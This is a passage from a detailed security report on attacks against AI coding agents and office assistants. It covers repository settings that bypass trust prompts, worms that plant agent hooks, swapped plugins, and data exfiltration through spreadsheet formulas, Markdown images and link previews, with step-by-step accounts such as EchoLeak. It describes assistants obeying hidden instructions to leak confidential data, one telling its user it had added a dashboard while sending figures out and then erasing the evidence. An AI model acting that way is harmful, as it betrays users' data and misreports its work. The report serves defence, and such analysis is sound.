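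The difference affects what Cursor had to fix. If it failed to ask about new files, it only had to ask in more cases, but if it asked after saving the edit, it had to wait for the answer before writing anything. SC Media also gives the fixed version as 1.3, but NVD's 1.3.9 is safer to use when checking an old installation.

The two Cursor flaws have nearly the same cause, but NVD classifies them differently. It lists the MCP flaw as command injection and the inclusion of untrusted functions, and the editor-settings flaw as improper authorisation. Improper authorisation is the better label for both, because Cursor interpreted the settings correctly but wrongly let the agent write them without asking the user.

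### Repositories that bring their own settings

A settings file written by someone else can also steer the agent. Anyone who clones a repository gets its settings files along with its code. To guard against hostile ones, editors and agents show a trust prompt that asks users whether they trust a folder's contents when they first open it. The prompt works only if the program ignores the folder's settings until the user has answered.

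Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got this order wrong. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains that the program set its permission mode before determining whether to show the trust prompt, and that the repository's own settings were among the files it used to set the mode. A malicious repository could select a mode that skips approvals, which would also suppress the trust prompt, so the session would start as if the user had already trusted the folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) rates the flaw at 7.7 and lists versions before 2.1.53 as affected. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) classifies it as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision.

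Skipping the prompt required no model output, but once it is skipped, the commands the model writes no longer need approval. An attacker would still have to get the model to write a harmful command, perhaps through instructions elsewhere in the repository, or wait for it to write one by mistake.

Claude Code has had other flaws of this type that did not involve a model. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) concerns Yarn, another package manager for JavaScript. Claude Code could check Yarn's version before the user had answered the trust prompt, and with some versions of Yarn this check loaded the project's settings and ran code named in them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a flaw from April 2026 in which Claude Code used a file inside the repository to decide whether the folder belonged to a project the user already trusted. An attacker who knew or guessed the location of a trusted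 project could bypass the prompt, and the repository's hooks would run immediately.

In each case, the program used the folder's contents before determining whether they were safe to trust. The Yarn flaw is the hardest of these to anticipate, because the makers of Claude Code had to know what Yarn, a separate program, does when someone checks its version.

Even when a program asks the user for confirmation, the prompt may give little protection. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, which covers Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, describes how a cloned repository could run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress. On CI machines, which run unattended, the code ran without a keypress.

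### Worms that plant start-up hooks

Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm and PyPI packages in May 2026, used settings files to stay on machines it had infected. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* describes how the worm steals credentials for GitHub and cloud services, then looks for npm tokens it can use to infect the same maintainer's other packages. The worm also adds hooks to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code so that it runs again when the programmer next starts either one.

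According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, the hooks run at the start of a session, before the user types anything. They run with the agent's full permissions and without a prompt or visible output. The worm also searches the machine for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and plants the same hooks there. Uninstalling the infected package therefore isn't enough, and Expel advises checking the settings of both programs.

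The commands come from the worm, not a language model, and Claude Code's software runs them much as a system scheduler runs the jobs on its list. Sonar likewise compares the method to older malware that hid in such schedulers. OpenSourceMalware objects to calling the method new, because since late 2025 Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, had been planting VS Code tasks that run when a developer opens a folder. The VS Code method works equally well on programmers who have never used an AI tool.

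A successor called Hades can spread without an infected package. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports that the worm uses one stolen GitHub token to add settings files to every repository the victim can change. It then steals credentials when another developer opens a copy of one of those repositories. By June, it had reached 73 Microsoft repositories.

The Hades worm targets four tools. For Claude Code, Gemini and VS Code, it adds files that can specify commands. For Cursor, it adds rules, which are written guidance for the model, so an attack through them would depend on the model following them. Fogel says that several of the planted files act without a prompt, but doesn't say that all of them do.

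### Plugins that differed from the reviewed version

Some users install hooks deliberately as part of a plugin, a package of additions to a coding agent that may also contain skills and MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) notes that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs with the user's full permissions and outside any sandbox. A skill may call a command that runs a script, and the script may contact a server, but the user has approved only the installation. If a plugin has no fixed version, a malicious change in its repository reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

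Marketplaces deal with this by pinning plugins. They review one version and record its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for that exact state of the code. The agent should then install only that version, as a package manager does when it installs from a lockfile.

In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that pinning plugins to a reviewed version had failed as a safeguard in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would install that code and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell*, report a clean installation of the reviewed version.

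AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing to trigger the swap. But the victim must use the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. Such control is realistic, since AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills through their repositories. AIR has an interest in making the flaw look serious, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response, which supports the central finding.

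The swap involves no model output. The replacement plugin might contain instructions for the model, but it could just as well contain a hook, which does not depend on the model following instructions.

The simple fix is for the agent to compare the fetched code's fingerprint with the pinned one and stop if they differ. This comparison has an exact answer, unlike a judgement about whether text is hostile. Claude Code has included the fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released one for Copilot, and Google had said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Marketplaces can't fully protect users of those two products, because the check has to happen inside the agent. Even a correct check guarantees only that the code is the version somebody reviewed, and the reviewer may have missed something in it.

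### Attacks on real victims

In the known attacks on real people, malware or its operators planted the files. Mini Shai-Hulud and Hades infected real projects, and Lazarus Group used the VS Code method against developers.

There is no comparable evidence for the flaws in which a model writes the file. On 13 August 2025, the day after the Copilot flaw was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of it. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reports that Microsoft assessed the flaw as not exploited and exploitation as "less likely". MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) includes a similar CISA finding, dated 5 August, for Cursor's MCP flaw. NVD's entry for the editor-settings flaw mentions no attack. These assessments come from the first days after disclosure, so they can't rule out later attacks on people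 who had not updated.

AIR's account of Plugin4Shell and the advisories on Claude Code's trust prompt likewise describe what an attacker could do, not attacks on actual users.

One reason for the difference may be that malware already running on a machine can edit a settings file directly, without using a model. Prompt injection is more useful to an attacker who doesn't have access yet. It may also be harder to detect, because agents edit files routinely and there is little to show that an attacker caused a particular edit.

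### How well the fixes hold

Requiring approval for edits to settings closes the gap that the Copilot and Cursor flaws shared. Cursor now asks before its agent changes a configuration file, though it still saves other edits immediately. The request must come before the save, because restoring the old file afterwards may be too late. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* points out that restoring a file doesn't reverse commands that have already run. The request can show the text that will take effect, but the user still has to recognise that a line in an unfamiliar format will start a program.

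VS Code has a similar approval step for sensitive files. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this step may not stop changes made by commands and other tools, and that modes which approve actions automatically can bypass it. If every shell command needs approval, the user gets another chance to stop the change. But if some commands are allowed to run without approval, one of them may be able to write to the same file.

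These approvals rely on a list of protected paths, the files and folders that an agent may not change without approval. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a flaw, published in October 2025, in how Cursor checked paths against its list. The check was case-sensitive even on systems where the file system is not, so the agent could reach a protected file by using different capitalization in its name. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

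A check can work correctly and still miss dangerous files because its list is incomplete. Embrace The Red told Microsoft that Copilot could also write to VS Code's task file and add MCP servers, and warned that one agent might loosen the permissions of another working in the same project. To protect every dangerous path, an agent's developer would have to know which files every other program on the user's machine loads. The same problem arises with sandboxes when a program outside the sandbox loads a file that an agent wrote inside it.

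Trust prompts help with a stranger's repository, provided nothing in the folder can influence them. They help much less against Hades, whose files arrive in projects that developers already trust. Approval is also very broad. In VS Code, it covers the workspace's MCP servers as well as its code, and a programmer who wants to work on the project has little choice but to give it. Vendors still rely heavily on these prompts. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor declined to fix a prompt injection because it expected the trust feature to deal with it.

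Stricter approval settings don't make up for a failed trust prompt. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's manual mode the agent starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. These approvals apply to actions the model requests. The program itself runs the hooks it finds in a settings file, so even a user who reviews every request may never be asked about them.

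Keeping the most powerful settings out of the project would be more reliable. If a project file could neither waive approvals nor start a program, Copilot could not have switched off its confirmations through one, and a cloned repository could not have set Claude Code's permission mode. It would also be less convenient, because teams use shared project files to give everyone the same tools. The user's personal settings would also need protection from the agent, since the Cursor flaw, by Aim's account, involved a global file. None of this would stop a worm like Mini Shai-Hulud once it is running, because it has the user's rights and can write to the personal settings too.

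## Spreadsheet formulas written by assistants

A spreadsheet calculates a formula as soon as it is entered in a cell. Most formulas only add numbers or look up values, but some fetch content from the internet by sending a request, which can include data from the workbook. An assistant that can write in cells can therefore send data out of a workbook without using a shell.

### How a formula sends data

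Excel's IMAGE function displays a picture in a cell. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE function*, the formula contains the web address of the picture file. Excel contacts the server at that address and displays the picture it returns. The server uses the address to find the picture, so its operator can read the full address.

Suppose a bakery's workbook contains a sales forecast of 48,200 euros, and an assistant writes an IMAGE formula with an address that points to a stranger's server and ends in "forecast=48200". When Excel requests the picture, the forecast appears in the server's log. The stranger gets the number even if the server returns a blank picture or none at all.

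*AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, an overview by the security company PromptArmor, lists other functions that contact the internet, such as WEBSERVICE in Excel and IMPORTXML in Google Sheets. HYPERLINK is less dangerous because it sends nothing until someone clicks. Some formulas can also reach other programs on the same computer through Dynamic Data Exchange, an old Microsoft technology. The setting that lets Excel start such programs is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents*.

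Many people can influence the text an assistant reads in a workbook. PromptArmor mentions tables copied from websites, suppliers' templates, and customer database exports that include free-text fields outsiders filled in. An attacker can write instructions in the same colour as the cell's background, so a person sees an empty cell but the model still reads the text.

### Three assistants, three approval designs

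PromptArmor attacked three spreadsheet assistants between November 2025 and May 2026. In each demonstration, the user asked the assistant to work with a confidential financial model (a workbook that projects a company's revenue and costs) and an imported sheet that contained hidden instructions.

| | Ramp's Sheets AI | Claude for Excel | ChatGPT for Google Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | None | A request that did not show the formula | Required for edits, but a script ran without it |
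| What sent the data | An IMAGE formula | An IMAGE formula | A script |
| What the attacker received | Figures from the financial model | A summary of the financial model | 12 workbooks |
| Company's response | A fix after 25 days | A warning that shows the formula | Removal of the model's ability to write scripts |

### Ramp: no approval

Ramp, a financial technology company, offers a spreadsheet with a built-in agent. The company says the agent adds formulas, drags them across cells and checks the results, much as a person would. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, by PromptArmor, describes how hidden instructions led the agent to collect financial figures and put them in the address of an IMAGE formula. The agent inserted the formula without asking the user, and the figures reached PromptArmor's server.

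Checking that a formula works does not prevent this attack, because a formula that sends data to an attacker and displays a picture works as written. Asking the user to approve every cell would make the product much less appealing, since Ramp advertises cutting four hours of work to six minutes. A narrower rule would let the agent write ordinary formulas freely and stop only those that contact the internet.

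PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, saying the report had arrived while it was changing disclosure programmes, and announced a fix on 16 March. It is unclear whether the agent now asks before inserting such a formula or cannot insert one at all. Ramp was still offering the product in April.

### Claude for Excel: approval without the formula

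Claude for Excel is an add-in that puts Anthropic's model in a panel beside the workbook. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack from 18 November 2025, when the add-in was in private testing. Hidden text presented the attacker's server as an image-generation tool and contained instructions for Claude to use it whenever the user wanted a visualisation. The user then asked for a summary of the financial model and a visualisation, which gave Claude an apparently legitimate reason to use the tool.

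Claude asked for permission to "set a cell range" under the heading "Add visualization", but the request showed neither the formula nor the address. The user approved what looked like a chart. Excel then calculated an IMAGE formula containing a summary of the company's revenue growth and margins, and displayed a single white pixel. Claude told the user that it had added a professional financial dashboard.

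Anthropic had already listed IMAGE in October 2025 among the functions whose use a person could approve. The approval prompt therefore appeared at the right time, before the formula entered the cell, but it left out the information the user needed to decide.

In some runs, Claude also accidentally removed the evidence. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that an error had occurred, and replaced the formula with an ordinary Excel chart. By then the request had reached the attacker's server, but anyone who inspected the workbook afterwards would no longer have found the attacker's address.

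### Anthropic's new warning

Anthropic had changed the add-in by the time PromptArmor retested it on 24 November, after the public test phase had begun. A larger warning now appeared when Claude was about to insert something that could contact the internet, but not every time. PromptArmor suspects that a language model decided when to show it. If so, hidden text may have influenced that model as it had the assistant, and kept the warning from appearing. The warning also left out invisible characters, so part of an address could carry data that the user would not see.

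The default model had changed too. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the hidden instructions much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, though not perfectly. Users could still select Sonnet 4.5, and the original attack still worked on it.

PromptArmor's later article on Ramp describes an improved version of Anthropic's warning, which is red and shows the full formula. Users can now see the address before Excel contacts it, but someone who rarely reads formulas may not recognise the danger.

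By June 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* listed more functions that trigger a confirmation. In October, WEBSERVICE was the only listed function that fetches external data; by June, the list also included STOCKHISTORY, TRANSLATE and several others. A fixed list is more predictable than a model's judgment because software can search a formula for the listed names. But like a list of protected paths, it can be incomplete, as the additions show.

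Claude for Excel is now generally available to paying customers. Anthropic still advises them to use it only with trusted spreadsheets, because outside files may contain hidden instructions. This advice is sound but hard to follow in financial work, where analysts routinely import other people's figures.

### Why Excel's own warnings stayed silent

A picture in a document can send information to the server that hosts it. Microsoft calls such content a web beacon, and Office blocks external content by default to guard against it. When someone opens a workbook with external data connections, for example, Excel disables the connections and displays a bar to notify the user, who can then enable them. A setting for "linked data types" controls whether the IMAGE function can fetch a picture.

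Excel displayed no warning during PromptArmor's attack on Claude for Excel, in which the testers used a workbook they had created on their own computer. PromptArmor found at least four other situations in which Excel displays no warning: the user has marked the workbook as trusted, marked its folder as trusted, allowed linked data types for the current session, or allowed them permanently. Microsoft confirms that files in trusted folders skip its security checks.

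The result is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the default setting, which is supposed to warn users whenever they create linked data types. Microsoft's page on the IMAGE function says only that a message may appear. PromptArmor's test is better evidence of what a user would have seen, at least in that version of Excel.

Excel's warnings work best when dangerous content comes in a file from someone else. In this attack, the user pasted hostile text into their own workbook, and the assistant wrote the dangerous formula there. Excel treated the workbook as the user's own, although a stranger's text had influenced the formula.

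PromptArmor argues that Office's protections against macros, the small programs inside documents that have spread viruses for decades, do not apply because the hostile content is now plain text. That is true of the hidden instructions, but the attack also needs a formula that contacts the internet, and Excel can block that request. PromptArmor's first recommendation is that administrators restrict linked data types across the organisation. When that setting blocks an image, Excel shows an error in the cell.

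Google Sheets has a comparable control, which blocks the IMAGE and IMPORT functions from reaching outside addresses until a user gives permission (Poehnelt, 2024, *Google Sheets API*). The permission covers the whole document, so someone who allows external access to display a company logo may get no further warning when an assistant adds another image. The warning also gives users little help in deciding. In the forum thread *Warning*, a user had to search the spreadsheet for the formulas that triggered it and suggested that Google list the cells.

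### ChatGPT for Google Sheets: scripts outside the approval step

Google's permission applies to formulas, but OpenAI's extension for Google Sheets could also send data through scripts in Apps Script, Google's system for automating its office programs. Users who wanted to approve ChatGPT's changes first could turn off the extension's "Apply edits automatically" setting. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published in late May 2026, reports that a script could run without approval even with the setting off.

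The attack went as follows:

1. The user imported a sheet with instructions in white text and asked ChatGPT to help use its data in the financial model.
2. The hidden text led the model to run a script that the attacker controlled.
3. The script sent the financial model to the attacker's server.
4. It found a link to a budget workbook in the stolen data, copied that workbook too, and continued in the same way until it had taken 12.

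Pressing the stop button in ChatGPT's sidebar did not halt a script that was already running.

PromptArmor found that the script could change workbooks without approval, as well as read them and send them elsewhere. The setting arguably never covered reading and sending, since neither is an edit. But it also missed edits made by scripts, because the approval step covered only the assistant's normal way of editing a workbook. A stolen token bypassed Cline's release approval in much the same way.

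The script could also cover the sidebar with an attacker's imitation of ChatGPT or open a window that asked for a password. The extension's Google Workspace Marketplace page lists permission to display and run outside web content in sidebars, which would make this possible. Users could then no longer trust an approval request in the sidebar, since an attacker might have written it.

The same page, updated on 31 May, describes access to spreadsheets where the user has installed the application. This is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that took workbooks from across an account. OpenAI may have narrowed the extension's access after PromptArmor's report, but neither company has confirmed this.

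The user in the demonstration asked ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. This makes the model's behaviour less surprising, because it had been told to take instructions from the sheet. People do make such requests when a colleague sends a template, but the demonstration is weaker evidence of what happens when a user only asks a question about imported data.

### OpenAI's response

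PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May and received an automatic reply. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, heard nothing more and published its findings 17 days after the first message.

After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team replied that the company had overlooked the report in its disclosure process. OpenAI removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code, which it said should eliminate the risk to users of the extension. It also promised to reconsider how it isolates the feature and to review similar functions in its other products.

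Removing the scripts is a stronger fix than adding another approval request, because it doesn't rely on the user to recognise a dangerous script. However, ChatGPT can no longer automate spreadsheets this way. The change doesn't affect the approval of ordinary edits. According to PromptArmor's overview from May, ChatGPT requested approval once per session and then made further edits without requesting it again. This spares users repeated requests that they might stop reading, but one approval also covers formulas that the assistant hasn't written yet.

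The extension is still available. Its page showed more than 205,000 installations at the end of May, and a later copy in the Google Workspace Marketplace shows more than 3 million. As of July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* advised users to review formulas and changed cells, and to duplicate important files before editing. It presented these steps as precautions against incomplete or incorrect output and did not warn about hidden instructions. Duplicating a file helps users recover from a bad edit but does not protect against data theft.

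### Demonstrations and real attacks

All three cases are demonstrations, and there are no known attacks on real users through these flaws. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has an interest in finding flaws that worry companies, but its central findings are credible because Anthropic, Ramp and OpenAI each changed their products in response. PromptArmor wrote both the hidden text and the user's requests, and did not publish how often the attacks succeeded. Its results therefore show that the attacks were possible, but not how likely they were to work on an ordinary user.

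The absence of known attacks is only weak evidence that none took place. A request for a picture looks like normal web traffic, and the accidental chart in Claude for Excel shows how the formula can disappear from the workbook. Records may also be incomplete, because Anthropic does not include the add-in's activity in its audit logs for large organisations, although it has begun to make sessions available through a separate compliance service. By June, users could also have Claude record its actions in an extra sheet, but after an attack, that record would have been written by the model the attacker had manipulated.

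*Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a related Excel flaw from March 2026 involving a malicious script hidden in a workbook. The flaw did not depend on an assistant writing a formula, but the summary warns that Microsoft's Copilot assistant increases the risk. The title calls the attack "zero-click", but STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) reproduces an official assessment that user interaction is required. Microsoft rated exploitation as unlikely and knew of no cases when it released the fix.

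### Controls outside the model

Blocking outside connections in the spreadsheet program is the most dependable protection against malicious formulas, because it works even if the model follows hidden instructions and the user approves the result. It also blocks legitimate uses, such as loading product photographs into a stock list. An organisation could allow connections in workbooks that need them and contain nothing confidential.

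Written restrictions in the model's instructions are much weaker. The security company Pluto Security found that Claude was instructed in Excel and PowerPoint that it could not send messages or connect to outside services, but the software still gave it access to services the user had connected to their Claude account, such as email and a calendar. In PowerPoint, a single follow-up question got Claude to use the calendar. Anthropic replied that the text was product guidance, not a security control. Blocking IMAGE in Excel does not affect the connected services, so an administrator who wants to prevent this access has to disconnect them.

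Limiting what the assistant can read reduces the damage when other controls fail. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude can read only the workbook that is open in Excel, whereas the script in the ChatGPT case followed links to other workbooks. PromptArmor also recommends keeping material from untrusted sources out of workbooks that hold sensitive data. An analyst could have an assistant clean up an imported table in an empty workbook, then copy only the numbers into the financial model. An assistant that followed hidden instructions in the table would then have no confidential figures to leak, as long as it could not open other files or use connected services.

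## Chat windows that load what the model writes

Many chat windows contact an outside server when a reply contains a picture, as Excel does when a cell contains an IMAGE formula. A model can therefore send data out without having any tools, because it only has to write an address and the program that displays the reply will request it.

### From a reply to a request

Models usually format their replies in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, lists, links and images. The chat window converts this notation into a web page. Markdown gives an image as an address, and the reader's browser fetches the picture from there. Microsoft (2025) explains that hidden instructions can make a model add the user's data to the address, and the browser then sends that data to the server at that address "without any user interaction".

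An ordinary link can carry the same data, but nothing leaves until someone clicks it. Other programs remove that safeguard by opening links themselves.

| What the model writes | What sends the request | When |
|---|---|---|
| An image in a chat reply | The reader's browser or app | When the reply appears |
| A link in a chat reply | The reader's browser | When the reader clicks |
| A link in a messaging app with previews | Usually the messaging company's server | When the message is posted |
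| An address for an agent to open | Often the AI company's server | While the agent works |

The weakness is about as old as the popular chatbots. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes the blog's reports to OpenAI and Microsoft about automatic image loading in early 2023. Microsoft blocked most images in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added its first protection in December. By June 2025, Willison (2025) had seen attacks of this type on a dozen products.

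### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the organisation's own material, including the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). An outsider can't use Copilot but can email an employee, and Copilot may later read that email.

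In general terms, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information into the address of an image. A second filter, which removed outside links from replies, missed the way the model had written this one.
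4. The chat window tried to load the image. The browser would have refused to contact an unknown server, but the address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service on Copilot's list of permitted domains. That service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf and passed the information along.

For the attack to work, the employee had to ask Copilot something that would bring up the email, but Aim's researchers found that questions on various topics were enough. The employee did not have to open the email, click anything or approve a request. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and that the email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

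According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to a question, so the input wouldn't include everything the employee could open, but a single leaked answer could still contain a contract or a password.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them in May, before the flaw became public on 11 June. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. It is less clear whether they could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, whereas Aim Labs mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options for restricting outside messages, so the setting may not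 have been available before the fix.

There is no known case of criminals using EchoLeak. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and the official record reproduced by GCVE (2025) includes a CISA finding of no exploitation, dated three days after publication. Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, where the company could look for traces.

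Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while NVD rated it 7.5. Both agree that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. In its higher score, Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot itself and a slight risk of altered data.

Given the earlier cases, Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. Aim's narrower claim is easier to defend. It says that in previous attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the hostile material or the attacker could take only certain data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit.

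### Requests from someone else's server

Messaging apps often show a title and a small picture beneath a link. To get them, the app company's server opens the address as soon as the link is posted. This does little harm when a person has chosen the link, but an address posted by an agent may contain private data that the model added under an attacker's influence.

Willison (2024) described this risk in Slack and Discord in August 2024 and noted that programs posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. Turning off previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the leak. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio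 as affected.

PromptArmor ran a public test that let people check their own combinations of agent and app. The results show that an agent can be safe in one app and unsafe in another, but they don't measure what share of agents leak, because participants volunteered. The agent's developer may never have considered previews, and the messaging company can't easily tell which messages a model wrote. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual channels, and agent developers to use them.

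An agent that browses the web for its user can leak data without a chat window. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, hidden text in an email led the agent to search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from OpenAI's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no evidence of real victims.

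A leak can also occur when the user opens a message. Willison describes a flaw from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. No outsider received these emails, but opening one loaded its images from outside servers, and the image addresses could contain links for downloading the user's files.

### Web domains that models invent

A model can also write a false web address without an attacker's involvement, much as it invents package names. *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines what happens when criminals own such addresses. The researchers sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% led nowhere. Security databases already listed 13,229 of the addresses, or 0.6%, as malicious.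 The prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise, so ordinary questions would probably produce lower rates.

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 invented domains that anyone could register, but its own breakdown makes that figure doubtful. Of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere, it places only 10.8%, or about 87,000, on domains that had no owner, which is too few addresses to include 250,000 different domains. It describes the rest as missing pages or subdomains of existing sites.

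The researchers then watched for new registrations. On 8 March 2026 their models produced addresses on a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. Twenty-three days later someone registered that domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole payment details. Another domain, resembling a postal service's app, appeared in the models' answers 51 days before someone used it to distribute a malicious Android program.

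These were real criminal sites, but the matches don't show that the criminals got the names from a model. A brand name followed by "app" or "login" is an obvious choice for anyone imitating a company. In one case, involving a UAE bank, a criminal had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Whoever built the false marketplace used an AI coding assistant, but Unit 42 presents no record of the assistant suggesting the domain. Some matches would also occur by chance on such a long watchlist.

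The criminal sites that Unit 42 describes in detail target people, who have to click a link and then enter a password, pay or install something. A browser warning or a second look at the address can still stop them. An agent may open an invented address as one step of its task and act on the page it receives, or send a company's data to a service that does not exist under that name. Unit 42 considers agents the most serious target for this reason, but it documents no case in which an agent was the victim, so the danger to agents remains a reasonable prediction.

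### What the remedies cost

Microsoft distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely, such as filters and warnings to the model, from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. The EchoLeak attack got past a filter in its first step. Strictly limiting what the chat window may load can guarantee that a particular attack fails, as blocking outside connections does in Excel.

The simplest restriction is to load no remote images. Users then lose photographs and charts from other websites, which matters for a shopping assistant but little for one that summarises email. The service can still display pictures it has made and stored itself. Links need separate treatment. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in which clicking a link leaked user data hidden in it as invisible characters. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q assistant by making links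 unclickable, so users had to copy the addresses they wanted to visit.

An allowlist lets the chat window load images only from approved domains. The browser enforces it through a content security policy, a set of rules sent with the page that name the servers it may contact. Most images on the web still fail to load, and every domain added to the list brings some risk. Copilot's list was mostly Microsoft's own services, but one of them forwarded requests to any address. In January 2026 researchers took the contents of emails from Superhuman, an email program whose list included a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which stores data contained in a request, so an attacker could collect the data in their own form. Salesforce's list contained an expired domain, which researchers registered in 2025 and used to receive customers' data. Superhuman and Salesforce fixed these flaws.

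Salesforce's mistake was the easiest to prevent, since a company can check regularly that it still trusts the owner of each domain on its list. Preventing the other two required knowing what every service on a permitted domain does with the requests it receives. Redirects cause a related problem, because a trusted site may send a visitor to another site, and checking only the first address won't catch this.

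With a proxy, the company's server fetches images for the reader. This hides the reader's network address and gives the company one place to inspect and record requests. But an ordinary proxy passes on the full image address, including any data inside it, which is essentially what the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral recommend a proxy that accepts only signed addresses, to which the company's software has added a code. The signature helps only if the software approves images independently of the model's reply before signing their addresses. If it signs every address the model writes, the data still gets out. A strict proxy therefore has much the same drawback as an allowlist, and the company must also pay to run the server.

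The last approach restricts whole addresses. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic's web-fetching tool opened only addresses that the user had supplied or that earlier searches and fetches had returned. This blocks the usual attack, in which the model builds an address around private data, but it also prevents an agent from guessing a page's address or filling in a site's search address. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a way to leak personal details through links on pages Claude had already fetched, and that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

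According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address made up to carry someone's private data would not be in the crawler's index. If an address is missing from the index, the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it. New pages, private documents and personalised links are often legitimate but absent from the index, so ChatGPT often won't load them automatically either. The rule should also stop an agent from automatically opening a newly invented domain, but only until the domain's owner gets the page into the index.

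A small leak remains because the agent's choice of address can carry information. If an attacker owns two public pages, the agent's choice between them can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the user. Embrace The Red suggests blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would make longer messages harder to send this way.

Refusing remote images is the best default for an assistant that reads private email, because it prevents leaks through automatic image loading and users lose little. A research agent has to open outside pages, so OpenAI's rule suits it better. Either restriction has to cover every program that displays the model's text or acts on it. OpenAI's first protection against image leaks was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, so a reply that was safe in a browser could leak data on a phone.

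## Shell suggestions and commands that run by standing permission

Programmers often work with models in a terminal, a window for typing commands and reading the results. The terminal passes each command to a shell, which runs it when the user presses Enter. The user can read the whole line first, so pressing Enter serves as a simple confirmation. People often confuse four features of modern terminals, and only one of them, grey suggestions, normally waits for the user to press Enter.

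| What happens | What triggers it | Does it wait for Enter? |
|---|---|---|
| The shell shows a suggestion in grey | Typing | Yes |
| A completion script works out what could come next | Usually the Tab key | No |
| The terminal obeys control characters | Displaying the text that contains them | No |
| An agent runs a command | A request from the model | No, though the agent's software may ask for approval |

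### Grey suggestions and completion scripts

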